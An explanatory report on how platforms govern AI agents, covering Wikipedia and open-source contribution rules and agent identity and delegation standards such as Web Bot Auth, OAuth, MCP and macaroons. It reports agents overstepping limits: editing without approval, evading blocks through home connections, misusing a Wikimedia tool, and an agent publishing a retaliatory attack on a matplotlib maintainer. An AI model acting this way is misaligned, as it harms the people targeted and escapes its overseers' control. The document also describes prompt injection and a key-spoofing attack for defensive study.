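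The string worked only until the operator removed the weakness, but the block held because Wikipedia controls its own accounts. Gizmodo quoted an admission on the agent's blog that it had edited without permission: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair."

Editors disagreed about whether the old rules were adequate. Some argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" covers agents whatever technology they use. Others replied that the rule was meant for high-speed, high-volume editing, and that an agent can edit at a human pace. The policy's wording seems to support the first group, because it defines a bot by whether a human still makes the decisions. But the second group had identified the practical problem that a slow agent is hard to notice. On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been relaying its traffic through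 home internet connections and ignoring warnings.

The next day, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule on text, which prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with limited exceptions (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, so long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Bots that replace templates can still apply for approval, but the rule leaves almost no article writing that an agent could be approved to do.

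In June, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales defended not letting AI edit articles directly. He acknowledged that newer models fabricate less, but said the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

### Who may submit code

In open-source software, contributors propose changes through *pull requests*, which volunteer maintainers review before adding the code to the project. The projects described here all want a person to take responsibility for each change, but they differ on how much of the work AI may do.

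Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, allows people to use AI to understand its code or get ideas for a solution. Its *Contributing guide* bars contributors from submitting work they don't fully understand or couldn't have done without AI. Agents may not open pull requests, report problems or post comments themselves. Each pull request has a section for disclosing whether and how the contributor used AI.

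NumPy is a related library for numerical computing. Its *AI Policy* also forbids agents to submit code autonomously, and asks people not to let AI speak for them in discussions. The Carpentries, a teaching organisation, bans agent contributions across its projects in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, partly because it regards agents as a security risk. The policy exempts the organisation's own conventional automation.

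The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, lets AI do more. Its document *AI Coding Assistants* allows an assistant to find a bug, write a fix and test it. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must first try to reproduce the fault, and it must state clearly whatever it couldn't build or test, because maintainers already waste time on unverified reports. The assistant "must never send anything itself". Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's legal right to submit the code, and whoever signs takes full responsibility for it.

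Patches that had AI help should also carry an "Assisted-by" tag. The tag originally named the model, but some developers complained that this gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. In a September 2026 copy of the rules, the tag is just "Assisted-by: LLM". This is enough to tell reviewers that a model was involved, but it would make it harder to find other patches the same model helped write if its code turned out to have a recurring flaw.

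### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib through a pull request on GitHub, where the project's developers do much of their work. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The account responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

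Matplotlib already required a human in the loop for new code. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, as he explains in a series of posts called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than the fix would have taken, because he wanted to give a new programmer something useful to learn on. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running it, so they wouldn't have merged it anyway.

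The attack had some success. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to the agent's post. His estimate is informal and he was the target, but it's believable because few readers will work through a technical thread to check a 1,100-word accusation.

The agent's operator eventually came forward, anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent, MJ Rathbun, a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything it was doing. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading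 it before publication. (The statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", which from the context is probably missing a "not".)

The agent's personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when that instruction had appeared. After the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and kept it running for six more days without explaining why.

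Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack post without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His record of the account's activity supports the first explanation, because the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. But the record covers only public actions, and the operator could have sent private messages at any point. Which explanation is true matters little under the project's rules, because the contributor is responsible in all three cases, but Matplotlib didn't know who the contributor was. Wikipedia's procedure would at least have tied the agent to an established editor's account before its first approved edit.

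### Should some spaces be only for people?

Large social platforms face the same question but know far less about who their members are. X has threatened to ban users who experiment with agents. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, also has trouble telling agents from people. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots, though he notes that some of them may have been prompting real agents.

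A platform can instead label automated accounts or ask users to prove that they are human. Labels mostly depend on the operator's honesty, which a human check doesn't require, at least in principle. Pattison and colleagues mention Cloudflare's free Turnstile check, though such checks face the same arms race as other bot detection. Even a perfect check would show only that a person was there when it ran, and that person could then hand the account to an agent.

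The argument for human-only spaces is strongest where the purpose is for people to take part. A shop still makes its sale when an agent buys a printer for somebody. But if an agent takes a beginner's task at matplotlib, the maintainer may get the same code without gaining a new programmer, and the time spent on teaching is lost. This also limits the argument that people should be free to delegate whatever they are entitled to do, because a learner who delegates an exercise hasn't really done it. As models improve, poor code becomes a weaker reason to exclude agents, but the argument about learning still holds.

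Shambaugh also argues that communities rely on reputation to keep people honest. A human contributor who publishes a false attack risks their standing, but an operator can delete an agent and start another without facing consequences for what the first one did.

People can't reliably recognise an agent from its writing, so a ban on agents will also catch some humans. Matplotlib's maintainers reject low-value contributions that they "believe are AI generated", and someone who writes awkwardly may have no good way to prove them wrong. In the comments under one of Shambaugh's posts, readers accused a commenter of being an AI agent, and someone objected that they had no proof. The Carpentries have a gentler procedure, in which maintainers send a standard message asking for changes, clarification or human review. This gives a wrongly suspected contributor a chance to answer.

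Stricter checks would reduce the guessing, but everyone would have to go through them, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Wikipedia protects its editors' real identities, so it can't easily demand a name from each person it suspects of running an agent.

Some people also need assistants to take part at all. Matplotlib and NumPy both allow AI translation, which helps contributors who aren't comfortable in English. Neither exception clearly covers someone who can't use a keyboard and has an agent post comments they dictate. Matplotlib's ban on agents "directly interacting" with the project seems to exclude that person even if every idea is their own. It would be fairer to ask whether a person decided on and approved the contribution, but maintainers can see who posted a comment much more easily than who thought about it.

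### Whether anyone follows the rules

The evidence on compliance consists of individual cases, which are biased towards agents that were easy to catch. TomWikiAssist, for example, disclosed that it was an AI agent when challenged. An agent that edits slowly, writes plainly and never mentions its operator wouldn't be counted.

Even people inside a project don't always cooperate with its disclosure rules. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, offered to write down the Linux policy but didn't commit to enforcing it. Corbet (2026) reported in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that by July 2026 at least one maintainer was removing the "Assisted-by" tags from patches before accepting them. Counting the tags in the finished code would therefore understate how often contributors disclose their use of AI, and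 it would also miss contributors who never disclosed it.

The most serious breaches in 2026 came from OpenAI's agents. A swarm of them hijacked a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had been active on its sites too. They had made test edits and changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from elsewhere through it (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*).

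The agents had also crawled millions of pages. The English Wikipedia's bot policy forbids downloading large parts of the encyclopedia page by page and directs operators to ready-made copies of the database. Hundreds of thousands of queries to another Wikimedia service may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised any data, but its staff began investigating only after reading about similar incidents elsewhere.

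Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained about how much effort it took to work out whose agents they were. She asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for non-profit sites to identify, so the sites can choose how to deal with them.

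## How can a network tell which agent it is dealing with and who is behind it?

Wikimedia traced the agents on its sites to the company that ran them, OpenAI. A network may also want to know which particular agent is acting and which person or organisation it acts for. Web Bot Auth, the leading method for checking agents, can identify at most the company that runs an agent.

Thousands of people may use the same shopping agent at once, so a shop that knows which company is behind the agent still can't tell whose agent ordered a particular printer. The agent may start a *subagent*, a second agent that handles part of the task, such as comparing prices. Heather Flanagan, who writes on digital identity, admits in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) that her field has often been vague about the difference between a piece of software and one running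 copy of it.

Flanagan also doubts that every service needs all of this information. A shop that wants to protect its servers only needs to be able to count an agent's requests and slow them down. It can check that an agent has authority to spend $300 without learning who gave that authority. But if the agent orders ten printers by mistake, somebody will eventually have to identify the person or company responsible.

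### One request under Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for signing automated requests, so that a website can check which service sent them. It uses a *key pair*, two matching pieces of data. The holder of the private key can produce signatures, and anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't forge them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure. If a shopping agent wants to open a printer's product page, it works roughly like this:

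1. The agent provider creates a key pair and keeps the private key secret. It publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a small file at a reserved address on the provider's own domain.
2. The agent prepares its request for the page and signs parts of it with the private key. It has to sign at least the shop's domain and the address of the provider's directory, along with a creation time and an expiry time.
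3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. *Signature-Agent* gives the provider's domain. *Signature-Input* lists what the agent signed, the two times and a fingerprint of the key. *Signature* contains the signature itself.
4. The shop's server fetches the provider's key directory, or uses a stored copy if it has dealt with this provider before. A company that stands in front of the shop, such as Cloudflare, can do this instead.
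5. The server picks out the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature against the request it received.
6. The shop decides what to do with the visitor.

A server checking an agent's signature may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to decide, for instance because the provider's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise servers to keep the undecided cases separate, so that a provider's outage doesn't make its agents look like impostors.

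Meunier and Major require servers that store keys from many directories to look up the directory's address and the key together. Otherwise, an attacker could get a server to store the attacker's own key, then send a request that names OpenAI's directory but carries the attacker's signature. A server that looks up keys by fingerprint alone would find a match and record the visitor as OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the server would never have contacted its directory.

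### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from the named directory signed the listed parts of the request. A network can therefore detect a bot that merely copies a well-known agent's name, provided the real agent always signs.

The signature doesn't identify the user, and it can't show that the user asked for a printer. An agent may add a signed statement of its purpose, but the signature proves only that the agent made the statement. Nor is the signature evidence of good conduct, because an agent hijacked through prompt injection will keep signing its requests. Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar point in *Intent, Not Identity*: an identity check doesn't establish whether an agent should be given access.

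Even a signed request may not identify the company behind an agent. Cloudflare defines a "signed agent" as one that an end user generally directs and whose hosting platform signs its requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other businesses run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, though Amazon plans to give customers separate keys, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Until then, a shop that receives one of these requests can tell that the agent runs on Amazon's service, but not which business set it up.

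A signature may also cover too little to serve as a record of an order. If the agent signs only the minimum, anyone who sees the request can reuse its signature for any other page or order at the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. An agent can tie the signature more closely to one request, but the signature still won't cover the contents of an order form unless the agent adds a separate checksum. The draft makes the checksum optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A shop that wants proof of what an agent ordered should require it.

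If someone steals a private key, the provider can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Servers will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies of the directory. The sample directory in the draft lets them keep a copy for a day, so the stolen key could work for up to a day after the provider acts.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth isn't yet a standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group that October. The group adopted the current draft on 1 September 2026. The draft will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

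Companies started using the method well before that. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses. Rijo also lists Shopify as a supporter of the method, and reports that Visa and Mastercard built their agent payment schemes on the same foundation. Akamai, another large company that delivers and protects websites, is working on it with OpenAI and Amazon.

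Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, about three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse and complained that it didn't identify itself. Meta didn't announce the change, but the detection firm DataDome noticed it and found that few requests carried a signature, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Because Muse accounts for so much agent traffic, Meta could probably do more than anyone else to spread the use of signatures by signing all of Muse's requests.

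Signing only some of an agent's requests is much less useful than it sounds. An unsigned request in Muse's name may be fake, or it may be one of the many real requests that Meta hasn't signed yet. A site can therefore give signed visitors better treatment, but it can't safely turn the others away. Meunier and Major go further and argue that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. That is true today, when nearly all legitimate agent sessions carry no verified identity, but it would no longer be true for any provider that publicly committed to signing every request.

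### One signature, many users

If one customer of a large agent provider uses its agent to test stolen payment cards, a shop that blocks the provider's signature also blocks everyone else who uses that agent. In Cloudflare's example, this includes honest people who want to order pizza.

In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains that it lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent while still serving the rest. Cloudflare's principle is that users and sites should keep the same relationship, and the same security duties, when an agent stands between them. It also announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies, but did not name the members. The ID seems useful for banning a persistent abuser, but only if the provider makes new accounts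 hard to open, because otherwise the card tester will be back within minutes under a different ID.

The draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much of it arrives, without tying a request to a particular sender. Systems of this kind generally use *anonymous credentials*, which a site can check but cannot trace to their holder. For example, a shop might accept a hundred page views on one such credential without learning whose agent was browsing.

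The IETF group hasn't adopted this draft, but it has taken the idea seriously. In November 2025, Rescorla and other engineers pushed back on the signature proposal and asked the group to define the problem first (IETF, 2025). The working group's July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes to each approach (IETF, 2026). The two could work side by side, since anonymous credentials suit an agent that only reads product pages, while a seller who ships goods will usually want somebody to pursue if the payment fails.

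### A registry that can find the principal

In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, held a workshop on infrastructure for agents. Its 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Hadfield and colleagues describe the participants' proposal, which starts with the person behind the agent.

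An agent would register with a third party, link itself to its principal, and receive a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier* (PPID), which it could show to counterparties without revealing who the principal is. Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a licence plate, which identifies a car's owner only to people with access to the register. However, everyone sees the same plate, whereas "pairwise" in existing login standards means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so two services can't match their records. The workshop presumably used "pairwise" in this sense too, and much of the scheme's privacy depends on it.

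The identifier shows that somebody is responsible, but gives no reason to trust the agent. For that, the registry would also store an *agent profile*, which should normally include:

- an "agent bill of materials", covering the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through and the agent provider
- the principal's identity
- what the agent may do, and who approved it
- details that depend on the setting, such as what the agent is trying to achieve

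Each counterparty would choose whether to ignore identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

In the printer errand, the shop ignores the agent's identity while the agent compares products. At checkout, the shop asks the registry whether the PPID is genuine and accepts the order once the registry confirms it. The registry doesn't tell the shop who the user is, but the shop still needs a delivery address, so the user isn't very anonymous. If the payment is fraudulent, the shop can ask for the agent to be traced. But if the name is in escrow, the shop may need a court's help to recover $240, and would probably rather take the loss. Small transactions would therefore still depend mostly on ordinary payment protections.

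Now suppose a small company's agent wants to rent 500 AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $250,000. Hadfield and colleagues list renting AI chips, opening bank accounts and synthesising biological materials as examples of higher-risk activities. The cloud company confirms the PPID and asks for most of the profile. It learns which company the agent works for, which model the agent runs on, and that the finance director approved a budget of $250,000. It can then contact the finance director before providing any chips. If the agent won't allow the query, the cloud company can refuse the order.

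The extra questions are useful only if someone has checked the answers. A registry that accepted any company name would establish little about who is behind an agent. An agent's stated aim is easy to invent, but a registry could verify its principal's identity and approval. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify how it would do so.

The proposal needs no new law or public body, and companies could start with existing standards. The AI AGENT Act would instead require agents to register with a federal regulator in return for access to large platforms. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, calls on the EU to build an identity system for agents in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026). It argues that European rules on digital identity are still written as if only people and organisations act online, so nobody can reliably attribute what an agent does.

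### Identifiers without a registrar

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) doubt that a central registrar could keep up with agents, because operators can copy and retire them at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another or share a registrar. They prefer *decentralised identifiers* (DIDs), which anyone can create from a public key. A DID leads to a document containing that key, and the agent proves that the DID is its own by signing with the matching private key.

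A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement that one party makes about another. The agent keeps the credential and presents it to whoever needs to check it. In the printer errand, a DID could show that the agent asking for a refund holds the same key as the one that placed the order, and a credential from the user's bank could show that the agent may spend $300. The DID needs no issuer, but it doesn't show who is behind the agent. The credential can show this if the shop trusts the bank that issued it. A complete system would probably need both, with the bank naming the agent's DID in its credential.

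DIDs therefore don't remove the need for trusted institutions, because somebody still has to vouch for the principal. They also make it easy to create a *Sybil swarm*, a group of identities that are each valid but controlled by one person. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can create DIDs and copy models at negligible cost. They propose combining the DID with a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its normal behaviour, and a time-limited link to a responsible human. If an operator secretly swaps the model, they expect the change in behaviour to reveal the swap.

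An agent may behave differently because someone has swapped its model, but an honest agent's behaviour also changes when its user gives it a new kind of task or its provider updates the model. A check strict enough to catch a swapped model may therefore flag many agents that have done nothing wrong.

### Copies, mergers and swarms

Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system to work for agents that exist for anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. The system would have to record which agents descend from which, since an operator can copy an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another.

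Cryptography alone can't tell a network which agent it is dealing with, because a signature identifies whoever holds the key. If an operator copies an agent together with its private key, no website can tell the copy from the original. If every copy gets a new key, the registry has to record a new agent each time, perhaps for a job that takes less than a second. Web Bot Auth mostly avoids the problem by letting all of a provider's agents sign under the provider's name, but then a site can't tell those agents apart either.

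Responsibility is harder to assign when agents are merged. If two companies combine their agents and the result places a bad order, a record of the agents it came from would lead to both companies without settling which should pay. It seems more workable to identify agents by their principal. Copies could share their principal's registration, and a merged agent would need a new one that states who is now responsible for it.

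This would help with swarms too, because a shop could limit each principal to five printers, however many agents the principal sends. But the shop would have to know which agents share a principal. The registry could give each principal one identifier per shop, which would let the shop count each principal's printers without learning a name or comparing records with other shops.

### Operators who never register

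Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. It doesn't require anyone to register an agent, and criminals have little reason to do so. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one domain and start again on another.

The workshop proposes requiring agents to identify themselves for actions that matter. An unregistered agent could still read product pages, but a bank could refuse to open an account for it. This works well for agents that admit to being agents, but one that poses as a human customer avoids the requirement unless the bank also makes human customers prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that such checks would be a nuisance for people.

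Many honest agents will also be invisible, because they work inside the customer's own browser or app. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends checking signatures when agents present them, but also limiting consequential actions whoever seems to be taking them. For example, a shop could ask the customer to reconfirm an unusually large order and provide a way to undo it. These protections still work when identification fails, so a shop with a small budget should probably start with them.

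### Who could follow the user around?

An agent's requests can reveal much more than a person's browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only part of that information. If several services could link the agent's activities to one another and to the user, they could work out the rest.

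Web Bot Auth offers some privacy because thousands of users share a provider's key. Meunier and Major also warn against tying a key to one human. But someone who runs a personal agent at home and signs with a key on their own domain doesn't share that key with other users, and every site the agent visits receives the same identifier. People who avoid large providers to protect their privacy could therefore be the easiest to track.

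PPIDs would help by giving each service a different identifier, and escrow would keep names from shops. The registry is a bigger worry. If shops ask it to confirm an agent at every checkout, it could build up a list of where each principal's agents do business, even without seeing what they buy. Hadfield and colleagues recognise that central registries may expose sensitive information, and want limits on what they collect, who may use it and for what purpose. A technical fix would be better than a promise to respect such limits. For instance, the registry could issue short-lived credentials that shops can check without contacting it, much as Web Bot Auth lets servers use stored keys.

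### New gatekeepers and small developers

An agent's identity is useful only on sites that accept it. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, compares its signed identity to a passport and says it has to keep building partnerships with the firms that check such identities. This gives those firms considerable power, especially Cloudflare, because so many sites route their traffic through its network.

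Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To appear on Cloudflare's lists of verified bots and signed agents, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes operators whose traffic drops off. Agent Community accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but also calls it gatekeeping. The traffic threshold is awkward for new developers, who may need to be listed to get any traffic.

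The defenders can point out that the protocol doesn't require Cloudflare. Any site can check signatures itself, without an earlier relationship with the agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, also propose a simple format for lists of agents, which anyone could publish on an ordinary file server. Each entry links to a card where the operator gives contact details, the agent's purpose, how many requests to expect, and whether a user triggers its visits. Their draft expires on 12 December 2026 unless they renew it.

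Competing lists would reduce Cloudflare's power if sites used them. But the operators write their own cards, so a shop would have to decide which ones to believe, and most shops will prefer to leave that to the company that already filters their traffic. An open format is still worth having because it lets sites leave a bad gatekeeper, though many will never look beyond the default list.

To sign requests, a small developer needs a domain, somewhere to publish keys and a safe way to store and replace them. At the November 2025 meeting, Brian Campbell suggested that mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they connect, would cost less. Meunier and Major preferred signatures inside the request because these survive when the request passes through intermediaries. Publishing a key is also cheaper than the older alternative, buying a dedicated block of internet addresses, which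 they argue is expensive and requires specialist knowledge.

A registry would probably cost more, because somebody has to verify each principal and keep the profile up to date. The workshop's proposal makes checks optional, so a low-risk counterparty can skip them. That helps a student whose agent compares printer prices, as long as shops do skip them. If a few large shops or payment companies demand a full profile for every purchase, small developers will have to pay for registration even though the proposal makes checks optional.

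## How can a user give an agent part of their authority and no more?

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it their password, or to let it work in a browser where they have already logged in. Neither method needs the website's cooperation, but both give the agent all of the user's access, which on a shopping account usually includes saved cards, past orders and the page for changing the delivery address. A password also keeps working after the task is done, until the user changes it.

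The user can tell the agent to spend no more than $300, but the shop can't enforce that limit because it never receives the instruction. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with credentials that don't state the agent's limits. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had shown that the agent was text-only software, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

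Hiding the password from the agent, as Meta says it does with Muse, makes the password harder to steal but doesn't limit what the agent can do inside the account.

### Consent, token, scope and expiry

OAuth is the common standard for giving one program limited access to an account held with another company. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline without ever receiving the airline password. An agent could use the same procedure to send the printer summary from the user's email account:

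1. The agent's software opens the email company's login page in the user's browser and lists the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in on that page, so the agent doesn't receive the password. A consent screen shows which program is asking and what for, and the user accepts.
3. The email company's *authorisation server*, the system that issues permissions, sends back a one-time code. The agent's software exchanges the code for an *access token*, which works as a temporary key.
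4. The agent attaches the token to its request to send the message.
5. The email service checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, and that its *scope* (the list of operations and resources it covers) includes sending mail. If the agent tries to read old messages with the same token, the service refuses.

This is a big improvement on a password, but the email company decides which scopes exist. If the narrowest scope is "send mail", the agent can email anyone, not just Alice.

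Expiry can also limit an agent less than it appears to, because the authorisation server may issue a *refresh token*, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. This is useful for long tasks, but the agent's permission then lasts as long as the refresh token does. The short life of each access token mainly limits how long a stolen token can be used.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, notes that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that one program then calls one service. An agent may keep working long after its user has left and call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged therefore tend to let the agent reuse the user's own token, or give it a broad key that never expires.

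### Acting for someone without posing as them

An agent that reuses its user's token is impersonating the user. If the agent sends an email, the email service records the user as the sender, and it can't apply stricter rules to the agent because it can't distinguish the agent from the user. In an *on-behalf-of* flow, the agent instead exchanges the user's token for a new one. If the new token identifies both the user and the agent, the service can tell the user's agents apart and block one without locking the user out.

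*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, includes a sample of such a token. Its subject is a user called Alex, and a separate "actor" field names the agent working for Alex. A second agent's name sits inside that field, so the token records the chain of delegation. The token only allows restarting one specific service. AGNTCY doesn't issue tokens like this yet.

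*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token lasts 24 hours and lets the agent read mail, draft mail and view a calendar. The agent can't send anything, so the user would have to send Alice's summary themselves, which helps ensure that they see it first.

AGNTCY's sample token has the user as the subject, whereas the OIDC-A sample has the agent as the subject and puts the user in another field. A service built for the first layout might wrongly treat the agent as a user if it received the second, so the industry will need to settle on one. According to *AI Identity*, as of April 2026 no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically.

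### A delegation that the user signs

South and colleagues propose adding delegation to OpenID Connect, the shared-login system built on OAuth. The user logs in to their usual login provider and registers the agent there. The agent then carries three tokens:

- The *user ID token* identifies the person and is the same as in an ordinary login.
- The *agent ID token* identifies the agent, and may describe what it can and can't do.
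- The *delegation token* states what the agent may do for this user and when the permission ends. It can also give an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

The user signs the delegation token, which contains references to the other two tokens, such as cryptographic fingerprints, so a thief can't attach it to a different agent. Any service that trusts the login provider can check all three tokens. In the doctor's case, the portal could have read in the agent ID token that the agent couldn't process video.

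Deciding what the delegation token should permit is harder. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a folder or a database. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can list resources and check them exactly. To make setting these limits manageable, a language model could translate the user's wishes into formal permissions. For example, a user might write that the agent can use the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model would list the directories, and the user would correct the list before it took effect.

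The user's review matters here because the model could miss a financial file stored somewhere unexpected. South and colleagues leave testing of how reliably models translate such instructions to later work. Resource limits also suit some errands better than others. A system can put a limit on a payment card because the card is a resource, but no list of resources captures the task "choose a decent printer".

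### What the two main agent protocols leave open

Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and data, and can use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to ask other agents to do things. Both protocols have authorisation rules, but neither specifies how much authority an agent should get.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out MCP's current rules, which date from 28 July 2026, build on OAuth and are optional. A tool that supports them must reject any token issued for a different tool, and it mustn't pass the agent's token on to another service. For example, if a malicious price-comparison tool sends the token it received to a shop's MCP server, the server must refuse it because the token was issued for the comparison tool.

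If an agent needs a permission it doesn't have, the tool can reply with the name of the missing scope, and the agent can go back to the authorisation server for a token that includes it. In MCP, this is called *step-up* authorisation. Under the rules, agents should request only what they need, but they should also include their earlier scopes in each new request so that they don't lose permissions they are still using. An agent's token can therefore gain permissions over a long task, and the step-up procedure has no step for giving them back. A short expiry time, with fresh consent afterwards, would limit the build-up.

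*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as established OAuth practice applied more carefully. For instance, an agent's software must now check which authorisation server a reply came from whenever the reply includes that information, which makes it harder to confuse one company's permissions with another's. But MCP leaves the design of the authorisation server to whoever builds it, so one compliant tool might ask the user to allow a single purchase of up to $300, while another might ask for access to their account.

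An earlier A2A specification left obtaining credentials outside the protocol. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause during a task and ask for authorisation, as AGNTCY explains. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause and ask in turn, until the request reaches a person. But A2A doesn't define what the person's approval permits, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It does include a warning that agents should not assume one approval covers later messages about the same task.

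A2A messages also have no field for the operation the sender wants. One agent might write "Restart payments-api in production", and the agent receiving the message has to work out which of its skills to use. A program that allows or blocks operations by name therefore has no name to check. AGNTCY suggests letting the sender declare the operation in a separate field. The declaration could only narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, because otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it. No such extension exists yet.

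These omissions are deliberate, and there is a good argument for them, because a hospital and a print shop need different rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the scopes in both protocols as coarse-grained. Users therefore learn very little from "supports MCP" or "supports A2A" about how much authority they are about to give away.

### Passing on less than one has

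When a shopping agent asks a helper agent to compare prices, it has to give the helper some authority too. Under the usual rule, called *attenuation*, each agent in a chain may pass on some or all of its authority but never more. OAuth wasn't designed for such chains. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that hands part of a developer's task to a ticketing agent, which would need several tokens nested inside one another.

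Some systems enforce attenuation with *macaroons*, tokens that anyone can restrict further but nobody can loosen. They rely on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a key and some text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the key. A shop with a secret key K could issue one like this:

- The shop computes s₀ = H(K, "may order here") and gives s₀ to the user.
- The user adds a spending limit by computing s₁ = H(s₀, "at most $300"), and gives the agent s₁ but not s₀.
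- The agent adds a time limit for its helper by computing s₂ = H(s₁, "until 14:35"), and gives the helper s₂ but not s₁.

The token carries the text of every condition and the latest fingerprint. When the helper presents it, the shop recomputes the whole chain from K, checks that the result equals s₂, and then checks that every condition holds. The helper can't remove the time limit, because it would need s₁ to produce a valid fingerprint without that limit. Adding "at most $500" wouldn't raise the $300 limit, because the order has to satisfy both conditions.

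The mathematics guarantees only that authority doesn't grow along the chain. Somebody still has to choose a suitably narrow grant for the helper, and Zhou and Zhang note that this choice may depend on a language model. A careless shopping agent can give the helper its entire $300 budget without breaking the rule. The rule also applies to each token separately, so ten helpers with valid $300 tokens could each spend the full amount unless the shop keeps a running total.

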